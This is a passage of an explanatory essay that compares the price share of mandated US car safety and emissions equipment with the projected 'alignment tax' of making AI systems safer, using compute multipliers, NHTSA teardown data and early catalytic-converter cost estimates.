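# The cost of mandated safety equipment compared with the projected cost of safer AI

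## What is being compared, and how to put it on one scale

Governments have long made manufacturers pay for safety. Carmakers selling in the United States must fit seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control, and drug companies must run clinical trials before they may sell a new medicine. Buyers end up paying for much of this through higher prices. AI developers may face a similar cost. An AI system that reliably does what people intend could be slower, more expensive to run or later to market than one built with less care, and researchers call this difference the alignment tax, or safety tax. Cars and medicines are the natural precedents for a law that would make AI developers pay it. How good those precedents are depends largely on whether any past mandate imposed a cost as large as the alignment tax might be.

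Suppose a car sells for $30,000, of which $1,500 pays for safety equipment. (These numbers are invented; engineers have measured the real ones by taking cars apart.) Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, costs $20 per million tokens of output, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a business research firm's profile of the company. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Suppose computing makes up half of that price, and a safer version with the same abilities needs twice as much computing. The safer version would cost $30, of which $10 would pay for safety. Safety would then make up 5 percent of the car's price and 33 percent of the safer model's price.

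The cost of a car's safety equipment is fairly easy to find because the equipment can be weighed and priced. A safer AI system does not exist yet, so nobody can take it apart to price it, and making it safer may involve losses of ability or time that never appear on a bill. The comparison therefore needs a definition of the tax and a way to express its different forms as a share of a price.

### The alignment tax and its kinds

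The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, since no government collects it and the cost includes developers' time, extra computing and weaker performance as well as money. At one extreme, "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, "Max Tax", alignment eliminates all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax probably lies somewhere between the two.

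Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it, and most discussion of the subject follows this distinction. According to the EA Forum (a site of the effective altruism movement), paying the tax means persuading individual developers to bear the cost, or helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. Reducing it means steering research towards algorithms that developers already know how to align, or making existing algorithms easier to align.

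A safety mandate mainly makes firms pay for safety. This addresses the coordination problem because each firm knows that its domestic rivals must pay too. Some mandates also lower the cost. A technology-forcing rule requires performance that existing technology cannot deliver at acceptable cost, which gives engineers a strong reason to find a cheaper way. A rule's cost after ten years can therefore differ a lot from any forecast made while legislators were debating it, and the same could be true of the alignment tax.

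Jan Leike, while leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to align a pretrained model, which has learned from a large amount of text but had no further training, well enough to release it.

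Leike roughly estimated the last two from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. He guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that amount would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage shrinks as models grow. The work took about nine months the first time, but once OpenAI had code and data to reuse, three months were enough for a fairly good result. These figures are old and come from a model that is small by today's standards, and Leike warned against extrapolating the trend. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new methods, and the time could increase again.

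*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses a different split, based on the race between safe and unsafe systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready about as soon. Each is roughly the absence of one of Leike's taxes.

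| Leike's kind of tax | What it damages, in Kokotajlo's terms | How it goes on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Performance-competitiveness | As the extra computing that would win the lost ability back |
| Development | Cost-competitiveness (cost of building) | As money, spread over everything the developer sells |
| Time to deployment | Date-competitiveness | As months |

Kokotajlo's and Leike's categories don't fully match, because Kokotajlo counts the cost of operating a system under cost, while Leike has no separate category for it. But Leike proposes to measure the performance tax by the extra computing a model needs at inference, when it answers requests. If an aligned model needs T percent more of this computing to reach the unaligned model's score on some ability, the tax is T percent. This measure turns a performance tax into an operating cost, and a developer can choose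 to sell a slightly worse model at the old price or an equally good one at a higher price.

The comparison depends on a baseline of what firms would have spent without a rule, which is hard to pin down for both cars and AI. Training on human feedback makes a model safer and also much more useful, so a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for it. Similarly, many car buyers would pay for good brakes without any law. The cost attributable to a rule is only what firms would not have spent without it, which can be much less than the total cost of everything with a safety purpose. Comparing the total cost for cars with only the attributable cost for AI, or the reverse, would bias the result.

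### From added cost to price share

Let the product without its safety features cost 1, and let *a* be the added cost, meaning the safety cost as a fraction of that. The full price is 1 + *a*. The price share *s*, the part of the full price that pays for safety, is

*s* = *a* / (1 + *a*).

For the invented car, *a* is 1,500 / 28,500, or 5.3 percent, and *s* is 5 percent. The two measures are close when costs are small, so which one a source uses matters mainly when costs are large. An added cost of 100 percent is a price share of 50 percent, and an added cost of 900 percent is a price share of 90 percent.

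The price share is useful because it runs from 0 percent (No Tax) to 100 percent (Max Tax), but it compresses very large cost increases into the last few points. At 98 percent, the product costs fifty times what it would have cost without the safety features, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. The scale also doesn't measure benefits, so a price share of 40 percent may be worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe, while 1 percent is a waste if the equipment does nothing.

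Most estimates for AI come as computing, so they need one more step. Write *k* for the compute multiplier, the number of times more computing a safer system needs to reach the same capability. Write *c* for the share of the unconstrained price (the price of the system built without the safety constraint) that pays for computing. The rest of the price, 1 − *c*, stays as it was. The computing part grows from *c* to *ck*. The new price is therefore 1 − *c* + *ck*, or 1 + *c*(*k* − 1), which makes the added cost *c*(*k* − 1) and the price share

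*s* = *c*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *c*(*k* − 1)).

Suppose computing makes up half the price, so *c* = 0.5. A safer system that needs 20 percent more computing (*k* = 1.2) then costs 10 percent more, and safety accounts for about 9 percent of its price. Running extra safety checks alongside a model might add roughly this much computing. Doubling the computing (*k* = 2) raises safety's share to 33 percent, as in the opening example. At *k* = 100, the price rises about fiftyfold and safety accounts for 98 percent of it.

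The same formula can be applied to Leike's own examples. In the first, an aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. Leike calls this a 100 percent tax, so *k* = 2 and the price share is 33 percent. In the second, the model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and he puts the tax at 40 percent. By the method he used for two answers, it should be 30 percent, since the model would have produced one of the four anyway. The price share is 17 percent with his figure and 13 percent with the corrected one.

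The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised models' scores on standard tests. When that happens, *k* is below 1, the price share is negative, and a developer would do the training out of self-interest.

The formula assumes that the seller passes on the full cost of the extra computing without adding a profit margin, and that each additional unit of computing costs the same as the last. A more serious assumption is that more computing can restore whatever ability the safer design lost. This is doubtful for some losses. If a developer makes a system safe by forbidding it to act without human approval, no number of chips will make it as fast as a system that doesn't wait. Where no finite *k* is enough, the correct entry for that task is Max Tax, although the same design may add almost no cost on another task.

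### How much of an AI price is computing

Estimating *c* involved much more guesswork before October 26, 2026, when Anthropic published its filing to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, or 55 percent of revenue. An amended filing a week later added the third quarter, and Sacra gives computing expense of $18.808 billion on revenue of $33.242 billion for the nine months, or 57 percent.

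When a company makes large losses, computing as a share of revenue is a poor guide to price, because investors are covering part of the bill. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's computing expense was 1.7 times its revenue. By 2026 its revenue nearly covered its costs. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts nine-month expenses at $34.5 billion, which leaves an operating loss of under 4 percent of revenue. Computing is about 55 percent of expenses and almost the same share of revenue, so *c* = 0.5 looks like a reasonable round figure, perhaps slightly low.

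Computing's share of revenue isn't stable, though. In the same accounts, it was roughly 72 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 48 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third. Part of the last rise came from the price of computing. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of it under short-term deals, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's statement that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A safety rule that suddenly raised demand for computing would push developers into that more expensive market, at least for a while, and the formula would then understate the cost.

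OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through the press, suggest that computing made up a similar share of its costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. This is only a rough proxy, because the payments to Microsoft may not all be for computing and OpenAI has other suppliers. Revenue that year was $13.07 billion, less than the payments to Microsoft, so the share of revenue would be useless here as a guide to *c*.

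Anthropic's computing expense covers both serving customers and developing new models, and a safety measure may raise only one of these costs. A monitor that reads every answer adds to the cost of serving, while a slower training method adds to the cost of development. In such cases *c* should include only the computing that the measure multiplies. If that were half of the total, *c* would be nearer 0.25, and doubling that computing would mean a price share of 20 percent instead of 33.

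The table gives price shares for three values of *c*, the highest of which is close to Anthropic's value for the first quarter of 2026. The table also gives the equivalent delay under two assumptions about how fast AI is progressing.

| Compute multiplier *k* | Price share, *c* = 0.25 | Price share, *c* = 0.5 | Price share, *c* = 0.7 | Months lost, six-month doubling | Months lost, three-month doubling |
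|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5% | 9% | 12% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 41% | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 58% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 69% | 82% | 86% | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 99% | 40 | 20 |

The choice of *c* matters a good deal for small multipliers but hardly at all by *k* = 100, where it isn't worth arguing about whether computing is 50 or 70 percent of the price.

### From computing to delay

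A developer that needs more computing can also wait for it. What counts here is effective compute, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts give equal capability. If a developer's effective compute doubles every *D* months, it has *k* times as much after log₂(*k*) doublings, and so

months lost = log₂(*k*) × *D*.

With an illustrative *D* of six months, a safer system that needs twice the computing arrives six months after the unsafe one would have. At *k* = 100 the delay is 6.6 doublings, or about 40 months. Delay grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier, so a tax that looks ruinous in money can amount to a delay of a few years. A developer can meet the extra computing need by spending more or by waiting, so adding the money and the months together would count the same tax twice.

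The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a delay into a price share. A developer that spends nine months on alignment while its rivals carry on would need 2^(9/6), or 2.8 times, the computing to keep up with them. At *c* = 0.5, that is a price share of 48 percent, compared with about 17 percent for a three-month delay. Leike's InstructGPT timings therefore amount to a surprisingly heavy tax if they are counted entirely as delay, but this probably overstates the tax, because a company can align one model while it trains the next.

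Six months is a round figure for the doubling time, *D*, and has some support. Spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Fourfold growth is a doubling every six months, and threefold growth a doubling every seven and a half. But spending is a poor measure of effective compute. It leaves out better algorithms and cheaper chips, both of which shorten the doubling time. If algorithms alone halved the computing needed for a given result each year, fourfold growth would become eightfold and *D* would fall to four months. Spending can also overstate growth in effective compute, because some of the money goes on serving more customers, which doesn't make the next model more capable.

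The time horizon of the best AI models is a more direct measure of capability, and it has been rising faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

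If a test showed that a safer model could handle only tasks half as long, the loss would equal about 3.6 months of progress, with no need to convert it into computing. It would be a mistake to use 3.6 months as *D* in the formula, though, because doubling the time horizon may take more or less than one doubling of effective compute.

Those months are more reliable for some kinds of work than for others. METR's earlier data, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months, nearly twice the 3.6-month figure. In a January update, METR (2026) cautioned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The tasks behind the 3.6-month figure are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's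 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

METR spent time inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes the speed-up largely to AI systems doing more of the research, and notes that growth in computing has not accelerated. If so, the gain is coming from better algorithms, and growth in spending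 won't reflect it.

If the doubling time has fallen from six months to three, every delay in the table halves, and the hundredfold tax delays the safer system by 20 months instead of 40. The shorter delay mostly doesn't help safety, because the safer system is still 6.6 doublings behind at any moment and a rival who took no precautions has the same lead in ability as before. A pause of fixed length also sets a developer back further as progress speeds up. Six months used to mean losing one doubling and would now mean losing two.

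Whether delay or price matters more depends on the kind of race. In one scenario Kokotajlo describes, the first system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it finishes 100 days late. In another, AI agents take over the economy over decades, so a delay of 100 days means almost nothing, but a price share of 33 percent could decide which designs survive. In a long political struggle between factions, he expects the quality of each side's AI advice to matter most and its price much less. Knowing the tax as a single figure, even an accurate one, is therefore not enough to tell whether developers could tolerate it.

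### Two thresholds

A tax or mandate counts here as substantial if its price share is above 10 percent, and as very large if it is above 50 percent. If computing makes up half the price, a safer AI system crosses these thresholds at *k* = 1.22 and *k* = 3. With a six-month doubling time, those multipliers correspond to delays of about seven weeks and nine and a half months.

Both thresholds are chosen for convenience, though the upper one has a plain meaning, since above it the product costs more than double. There is no economic or engineering reason to prefer 10 percent to 8 or 15, and a small change in assumptions can move a nearby case across the threshold. For example, 20 percent more computing is a price share of 9 percent if *c* is 0.5 and 11 percent if *c* is 0.6, and both values of *c* are well within the range of Anthropic's last three quarters. A mandate at 9 percent and an alignment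 tax at 11 percent are, for practical purposes, the same size. The thresholds are more useful for wider gaps, such as the one between a car with a price share of 5 percent and an AI system at 98 percent.

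## What teardowns show about the price of car safety

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pays engineers to take cars apart to find out what its rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), add to the price. These teardowns began in the late 1970s and now cover almost every rule that changed a part. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) combines the results into totals for each model year from 1968 to 2019. The average 2019 passenger car carried $2,428 of safety technology linked to these rules, or 9.2 percent of its $26,385 price. For light trucks, which include vans and SUVs, the share was 5.9 percent. Amounts in this section are in 2019 dollars unless noted.

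If computing makes up half the price of an AI system, and a safer version needs 20 percent more computing, safety accounts for about the same share of the price as it does for the car. Together, half a century of car safety rules account for about the same share of price as one fairly mild alignment tax.

### How NHTSA prices a part

The contractors try to buy the same models from before and after a rule took effect, choosing popular ones of different sizes from different makers. They strip each affected system down to its smallest parts, including parts welded together at the factory. They weigh every part, identify its material, work out how a factory would make it, and estimate the labour, machine time and tooling. The cost of the rule is the difference in cost between the old and new versions, excluding changes made for styling or cheaper production. When a rule adds a new device, such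 as the brake light in the rear window, they count the full cost of the device.

A teardown gives the cost of making one more part, but a carmaker also has to pay for research, administration, pensions and factories, and make a profit. NHTSA calculated from the accounts of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler that costs which vary with production were about 74 percent of sales. It therefore multiplies the cost of a part by 1.36 to get a wholesale price, and by a further 1.11 for the dealer's margin. The combined factor is 1.51, so a part that costs $100 to make adds $151 to the estimated price of the car. This factor is an average. Carmakers often recover less of their overheads on cheap cars, where competition is strong, and more on expensive ones. The $2,428 is therefore an estimate of full cost, and buyers of a particular model may have paid more or less.

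A teardown also gives the cost at only one time, and manufacturers usually get better at making things. Simons fills in the other years with a learning curve:

*C* = *C*₀ × *p*^(log₂(*V*/*V*₀)).

Here *C*₀ is the cost at the time of the teardown and *V*₀ is the number of vehicles sold with the device by then. *C* is the cost once sales have reached *V*, and *p* is the fraction of the cost that remains after each doubling of sales. NHTSA had teardowns from two different dates for five devices, which gave an average *p* of 0.93, or a 7 percent fall in cost per doubling. The cost of antilock brakes fell by 13 percent per doubling and that of lap/shoulder belts by only 4 percent. Head protection in the upper interior cost $16.62 in 2001, when 18 million vehicles had been sold with it. By 2019 the total was 306 million, about four doublings later, and the formula gives a cost of $12.35. Most of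 the yearly figures come from applying this formula to one or two teardowns, some of which covered only a few cars.

### The bill for a 2019 car

The table breaks down the cost for the average 2019 passenger car, in rounded figures. "Everything else" includes rear-view cameras, at $123. The last column shows the part of each cost that NHTSA attributes to the rules.

| Equipment | Cost | Price share | Attributable cost |
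|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | $402 | 1.5% | $93 |
| Frontal air bags | $365 | 1.4% | $365 |
| Side air bags and window curtains | $274 | 1.0% | $200 |
| Seat belts | $206 | 0.8% | $80 |
| Tire pressure monitors | $156 | 0.6% | $152 |
| Side structure and padding | $145 | 0.6% | $128 |
| Electronic stability control | $103 | 0.4% | $82 |
| Everything else | $778 | 2.9% | $505 |
| Total | $2,428 | 9.2% | $1,604 |

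No single rule accounts for close to 10 percent of a car's price. The most expensive, on protecting occupants in a crash, covers seat belts and frontal air bags and costs $570, or 2.2 percent of the price. Stability control costs $103 by itself, but it needs antilock brakes to work, and the two together cost $505.

The cost attributable to safety rules is 6.1 percent of the car's price. NHTSA calculates this from the share of cars that already had the equipment in the last model year before it formally proposed a rule. If that share was 30 percent, it treats 30 percent as voluntary from then on and attributes the other 70 percent to the rule. Most cars had antilock brakes before NHTSA proposed to require stability control, so little of the brakes' cost counts. The whole cost of frontal air bags counts because, apart from small test fleets, carmakers introduced them only after a proposal in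 October 1983.

This method assumes that voluntary fitting would have stopped spreading on the day of the proposal. That seems unlikely for equipment that was already becoming common, such as stability control, so the attributable figure is probably too high. If firms fitted equipment early because they expected a rule, that would bias the figure downward. The figures also depend on definitions. The previous edition of the study, from 2017, gave a total of $2,168 for a 2012 car, of which $1,513 was attributable. The new edition gives $2,319 and $1,458 for the same car, mainly because Simons changed which older equipment counts. The change in the total is about half a percentage point of the car's price, too small to affect the overall conclusion.

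The average passenger car also doesn't represent the new-vehicle market well. Light trucks outsold cars by more than two to one in 2019, and they cost much more while carrying slightly less safety equipment. Weighted by sales, safety equipment made up about 6.6 percent of the price of all new vehicles, including 4.1 percentage points attributable to safety mandates.

Safety equipment makes up a larger share of the price of a cheap car, because an air bag costs about the same in a small hatchback as in a luxury saloon. On a $16,000 car with the average equipment, it would make up 15 percent of the price, and the part attributable to the rules would be 10 percent. Together, the rules can therefore be a substantial cost for the buyers least able to afford it, though even on this car the belts and frontal air bags account for less than 4 percent of the price.

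A congressional hearing in January 2026 discussed whether safety makes cars unaffordable. Harkey (2026) argues that it doesn't in *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable*. Harkey heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, and points out that the cheapest Mazda 3 earns the institute's top award at $24,550, while optional extras can raise the model's price to nearly $40,000. This is good evidence that safety isn't what makes the average new vehicle cost $50,000. But it doesn't show how much less the cheapest Mazda would cost without safety rules, which is what matters to someone who can only just afford one.

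### How the cost grew

In 1968, when the first federal safety rules took effect, the equipment linked to them cost $352 per car. The table shows how that cost and its share of the car's price changed afterward.

| Year | Safety cost per car | Average price | Price share | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $449 | $18,360 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 1980 | $570 | $20,130 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 1990 | $912 | $26,547 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
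| 2000 | $1,632 | $30,284 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $29,104 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $26,385 | 9.2% | 6.1% |

The growth was uneven. Between 1976 and 1985 the cost fell from $607 to $552, because no major new rules took effect and the existing equipment became cheaper to make. The largest increase in a single year was $230, in 1994, when air bags and antilock brakes were becoming more common. That was under 1 percent of the price of a car. NHTSA has kept the yearly increases small partly on purpose. Since the 1980s it has usually phased rules in, requiring, for example, a quarter of a firm's cars to comply in the first year and half in the second, so that no firm has to redesign every model at once.

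Safety equipment's share of the car price later rose partly because the average car became cheaper. Its price fell 13 percent in real terms between 2000 and 2019, perhaps partly because buyers with more money moved to SUVs. At the 2000 price, the 2019 equipment would have made up 8.0 percent of the total.

### What air bags cost at the start

The $365 for frontal air bags is the price of a mature product. A legislator deciding whether to require air bags around 1980 would have faced a much higher price. That early price is the better comparison for a safer AI system that nobody has built yet.

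Running the learning curve backwards gives a rough estimate of what air bags cost early on. Based on the sales figures in Simons, carmakers had sold about 400 million vehicles with frontal air bags in the United States by 2019, about fifteen doublings from the first 10,000. NHTSA measured a 7 percent fall in cost per doubling for driver air bags. At that rate, a pair would have cost about $1,100 when only 10,000 cars had them. Added to an average 1980 car, the pair would have made up 5 percent of the price, nearly four times the mature share.

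This estimate is uncertain. NHTSA measured the 7 percent rate over only about five years of production, and a small difference in the rate compounds over fifteen doublings. At the 13 percent rate it found for antilock brakes, the early air bags would have cost $3,100 and the price share would have been 13 percent. Later air bags can also sense who is in the seat and inflate in stages, so the simpler early ones may have cost less to make. But a firm making only a few thousand air bags has to spread its development and tooling costs over very few cars.

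A mandate also increases production volume. Americans bought about 9 million passenger cars in 1980. If all of them had been fitted with air bags, the cost on the 7 percent curve would have been about $540 by the end of the first year, or 2.6 percent of the car's price. The price of air bags as an optional extra would therefore have greatly overstated the cost of requiring them in every car. The actual rule took effect only after a long legal fight, and by the time most cars had air bags, the expensive early stage was over.

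Direct cost estimates exist from the early years of automatic seat belts, which wrap around people in the front seats without their having to do anything. In 1983, fewer than 1 percent of cars had them, and a pair cost $513. By 1990, 40 percent of cars had them and a pair cost $367, although the mix of designs had also changed. Carmakers then abandoned them, and by 1997 no new car had any. The 2019 total excludes their cost, as it would exclude the cost of any safety technology that firms paid for and later gave up.

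### The weight penalty

Safety equipment added 239 pounds to the average 2019 car, or 7.2 percent of its weight. About a third of that came from protection against side impacts, which needs heavy beams and stronger structure in the doors and body. The extra weight is a capability penalty because it reduces fuel economy. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, calculate that the average 2019 car got 29.90 miles per gallon in government tests and would have gotten 31.61 without the added weight.

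The car therefore needs 5.7 percent more fuel for the same journey. This is like a compute multiplier of 1.057, but for fuel. Simons and colleagues put the cost of the extra fuel at $76 for the first year, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. Their mileage and fuel figures give $57, or $71 with the allowance they make elsewhere for real driving using more fuel than the tests.

Over the car's expected 179,000 miles, the extra weight of the safety equipment uses about 410 gallons of fuel. That fuel costs $870 at the 2019 price before tax, a sizeable addition to the $2,428 for the equipment itself. But if the extra fuel counts toward the cost of safety, all the fuel the car uses, about $16,000 worth, must count toward the cost of the car. Safety then makes up 7.8 percent of the cost of buying and fuelling the car, compared with 9.2 percent of the purchase price alone, so including fuel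 doesn't bring safety any closer to being a substantial tax.

### What the figure leaves out

The most serious omission is probably the car's frame. Carmakers strengthened it to pass frontal crash tests, but they also redesigned it repeatedly to save fuel, cut costs and change the car's looks, and NHTSA concluded that no teardown could separate these reasons. Another $211 in omitted costs would raise the total share of the average car's price above 10 percent, and another $1,034 would raise the attributable share above 10 percent. The belt and air bag rule would reach 10 percent by itself only if the frame changes cost more than $2,000, which is hard to believe because all the other safety equipment on the car costs less than that.

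The total also excludes anything that every car and light truck already had in 1965, such as basic brakes, headlamps and a horn. It excludes automatic emergency braking, which Harkey credits with halving the rate of front-to-rear crashes, and lane-keeping systems. As of January 2021, NHTSA had not proposed to require either. Both are now common, so a total for a 2026 car that included them would be higher. The study does not cover heavy trucks, buses, motorcycles, child seats, or repairs such as replacing air bags after a crash. It also excludes emission controls, which come under separate laws.

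At least one omission makes safety look more expensive than it was. Disc brakes cost less than the drum brakes they replaced, but Simons does not subtract the saving from the cost of the rules, because drum brakes are part of the excluded 1965 equipment.

### Costs beside benefits

In 2019 Americans paid $38 billion for this equipment and the fuel needed to carry it. Simons and colleagues value the benefits that year at $882 billion, 23 times the cost. They estimate that the equipment saved 40,099 lives in 2019 and more than 860,000 since 1968.

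Much of the $882 billion is the value placed on life and health themselves. The analysis values each life saved at $11.3 million, of which $9.7 million is for lost quality of life and the rest is for economic losses such as lost earnings, medical care and legal costs. Readers who distrust the value placed on quality of life can count only the economic losses, and the benefits are still $193 billion, or 5 times the cost.

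The 2019 ratio somewhat overstates the return, because it compares the cost of safety equipment in one year's new cars with the benefits from every car on the road, including older ones. From 1968 to 2019, benefits were about 16 times costs, or 3.5 times on the economic measure. The benefits also depended on people wearing seat belts, which fewer than 15 percent did in 1983 and around 90 percent did by 2019. The costs exclude the campaigns that helped persuade people to wear them.

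Mandated equipment does slightly better than voluntary equipment. It accounts for 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits, so regulators seem to have required some worthwhile improvements that carmakers had not already made.

Price is a bad guide to how much good a device does. By 2019 seat belts had saved more than 450,000 lives, according to Harkey, compared with 70,000 for frontal air bags and 29,000 for stability control. Belts had been in use much longer, and air bags mostly protect people whom belts already protect fairly well. Even so, the belts in a 2019 car cost $206, a little over half as much as its frontal air bags.

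## What catalytic converters were forecast to cost and what they cost

Most car safety rules required equipment that somebody was already making, but the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on exhaust pollution that existing technology could not meet, and gave carmakers until the 1975 models to meet them. This technology-forcing rule is a closer precedent for safer AI than the air bag mandate is, because nobody knew in 1970 what a car that met the limits would look like or cost. Clean exhaust is also like safer AI in that it mostly helps people other than the buyer, whereas a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Carmakers doubted that buyers would pay for clean exhaust.

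Carmakers met most of the limits five or six years late. By 1981, pollution controls made up roughly 7 to 10 percent of the price of an average new car. Some forecasts had been too high and others too low, and the size of the errors depends heavily on whose cost figures are used.

### Limits beyond the existing technology

From the 1975 model year, new cars could emit no more than 10 percent of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) that the 1970 standards allowed, as Freeman (1977) explains in *The Incidence of the Costs of Controlling Automotive Air Pollution*. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress chose the limits to protect health, regardless of cost, but it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone them by a year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed to meet them.

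Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) report in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, a study from the University of California, Davis, that carmakers got the delay they asked for and that weaker interim limits applied to the 1975 cars. They also report that in 1977 Congress postponed the original limits again and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. The table gives the limits in grams per mile.

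| Pollutant | Original limit | Due | Limit in 1975 | When the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

Even the 1981 deadline had exceptions. EPA let about a third of the gasoline cars sold in 1981 and 1982 emit up to 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and small American firms could get a waiver for nitrogen oxides. Otherwise, a carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, about twice the price of an average new car in 1975.

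The chance of a delay gave firms a reason not to try very hard. Chrysler spent 10 to 16 percent as much on emission-control research as General Motors and Ford did, and critics suspected it of stalling. Chrysler was a smaller company with less to invest, so its low spending doesn't prove that it was stalling. But a regulator who grants extra time when a technology isn't ready will find it hard to tell whether a firm can't comply or hasn't tried.

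### The two catalysts

Engineers had several candidates for meeting the 1975 emission limits, including diesel engines, rotary engines and "stratified-charge" engines, which burn a lean mixture of fuel and air. Most carmakers chose the oxidation catalyst, which worked with the engines they already made. It is a canister in the exhaust pipe where platinum helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. About 85 percent of 1975 cars had one. Honda met the limits with a stratified-charge engine instead, and Chrysler tried electronic control of the fuel mixture before switching to catalysts in 1977.

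An oxidation catalyst does not remove nitrogen oxides. To meet the 1981 limits, most firms adopted the three-way catalyst, which breaks those down as well. It works properly only when the engine burns almost exactly the right ratio of air to fuel, so it needs sensors and computer control. It also needs unleaded gasoline, because lead ruins the catalyst. Early reports were pessimistic about whether this combination would work at an acceptable cost, but it proved effective and reliable.

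### What the controls cost

Chen and colleagues collected cost estimates from earlier studies and converted them to 2002 dollars. One group of researchers estimated that the interim 1975 limits raised the cost of a car by $207 to $352 over an equivalent 1974 model. Estimates for all the pollution controls on a 1981 car run from roughly $875 to $1,350. Researchers made most of the estimates for 1981 cars in hindsight, while the 1975 range dates from the year those limits took effect.

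These costs can be expressed as shares of the average price of a new car. *Analysis of Light-Duty Vehicle Price Trends in the U.S.* (Abeles 2004) lists that price as $4,950 in 1975 and $8,910 in 1981, or $16,295 and $17,359 in 2001 dollars. Consumer prices rose about 1.6 percent from 2001 to 2002, based on the price tables in *Transportation and the Economy*, a chapter of the Transportation Energy Data Book, so the two prices are about $16,560 and $17,640 in 2002 dollars. The lower estimate for 1975, $207, is therefore 1.3 percent of the average price that year, and the higher estimate for 1981, $1,350, is 7.7 percent.

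These shares are probably too low, because "2002 dollars" can be calculated with either of two price indexes. By 2002, consumer prices overall had risen to 4.6 times their 1970 level, but the price of a new car of constant quality had risen to only 2.6 times its 1970 level. Chen and colleagues convert $240 in 1970 dollars into $633, a factor of 2.6, so they seem to have used the new-car index. Converting three forecasts they quote for the 1981 cars back to 1981 dollars also gives round sums ($260, $355 and $400) with that index but not with the general one. In 2002 dollars calculated with the new-car index, the average car cost about $11,000 in 1975 and $13,300 in 1981.

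| | Cost, 2002 dollars | Price share, general index | Price share, new-car index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step to the 1975 limits | $207–352 | 1.3–2.1% | 1.9–3.2% |
| All controls on a 1981 car | $875–1,350 | 5.0–7.7% | 6.6–10.2% |

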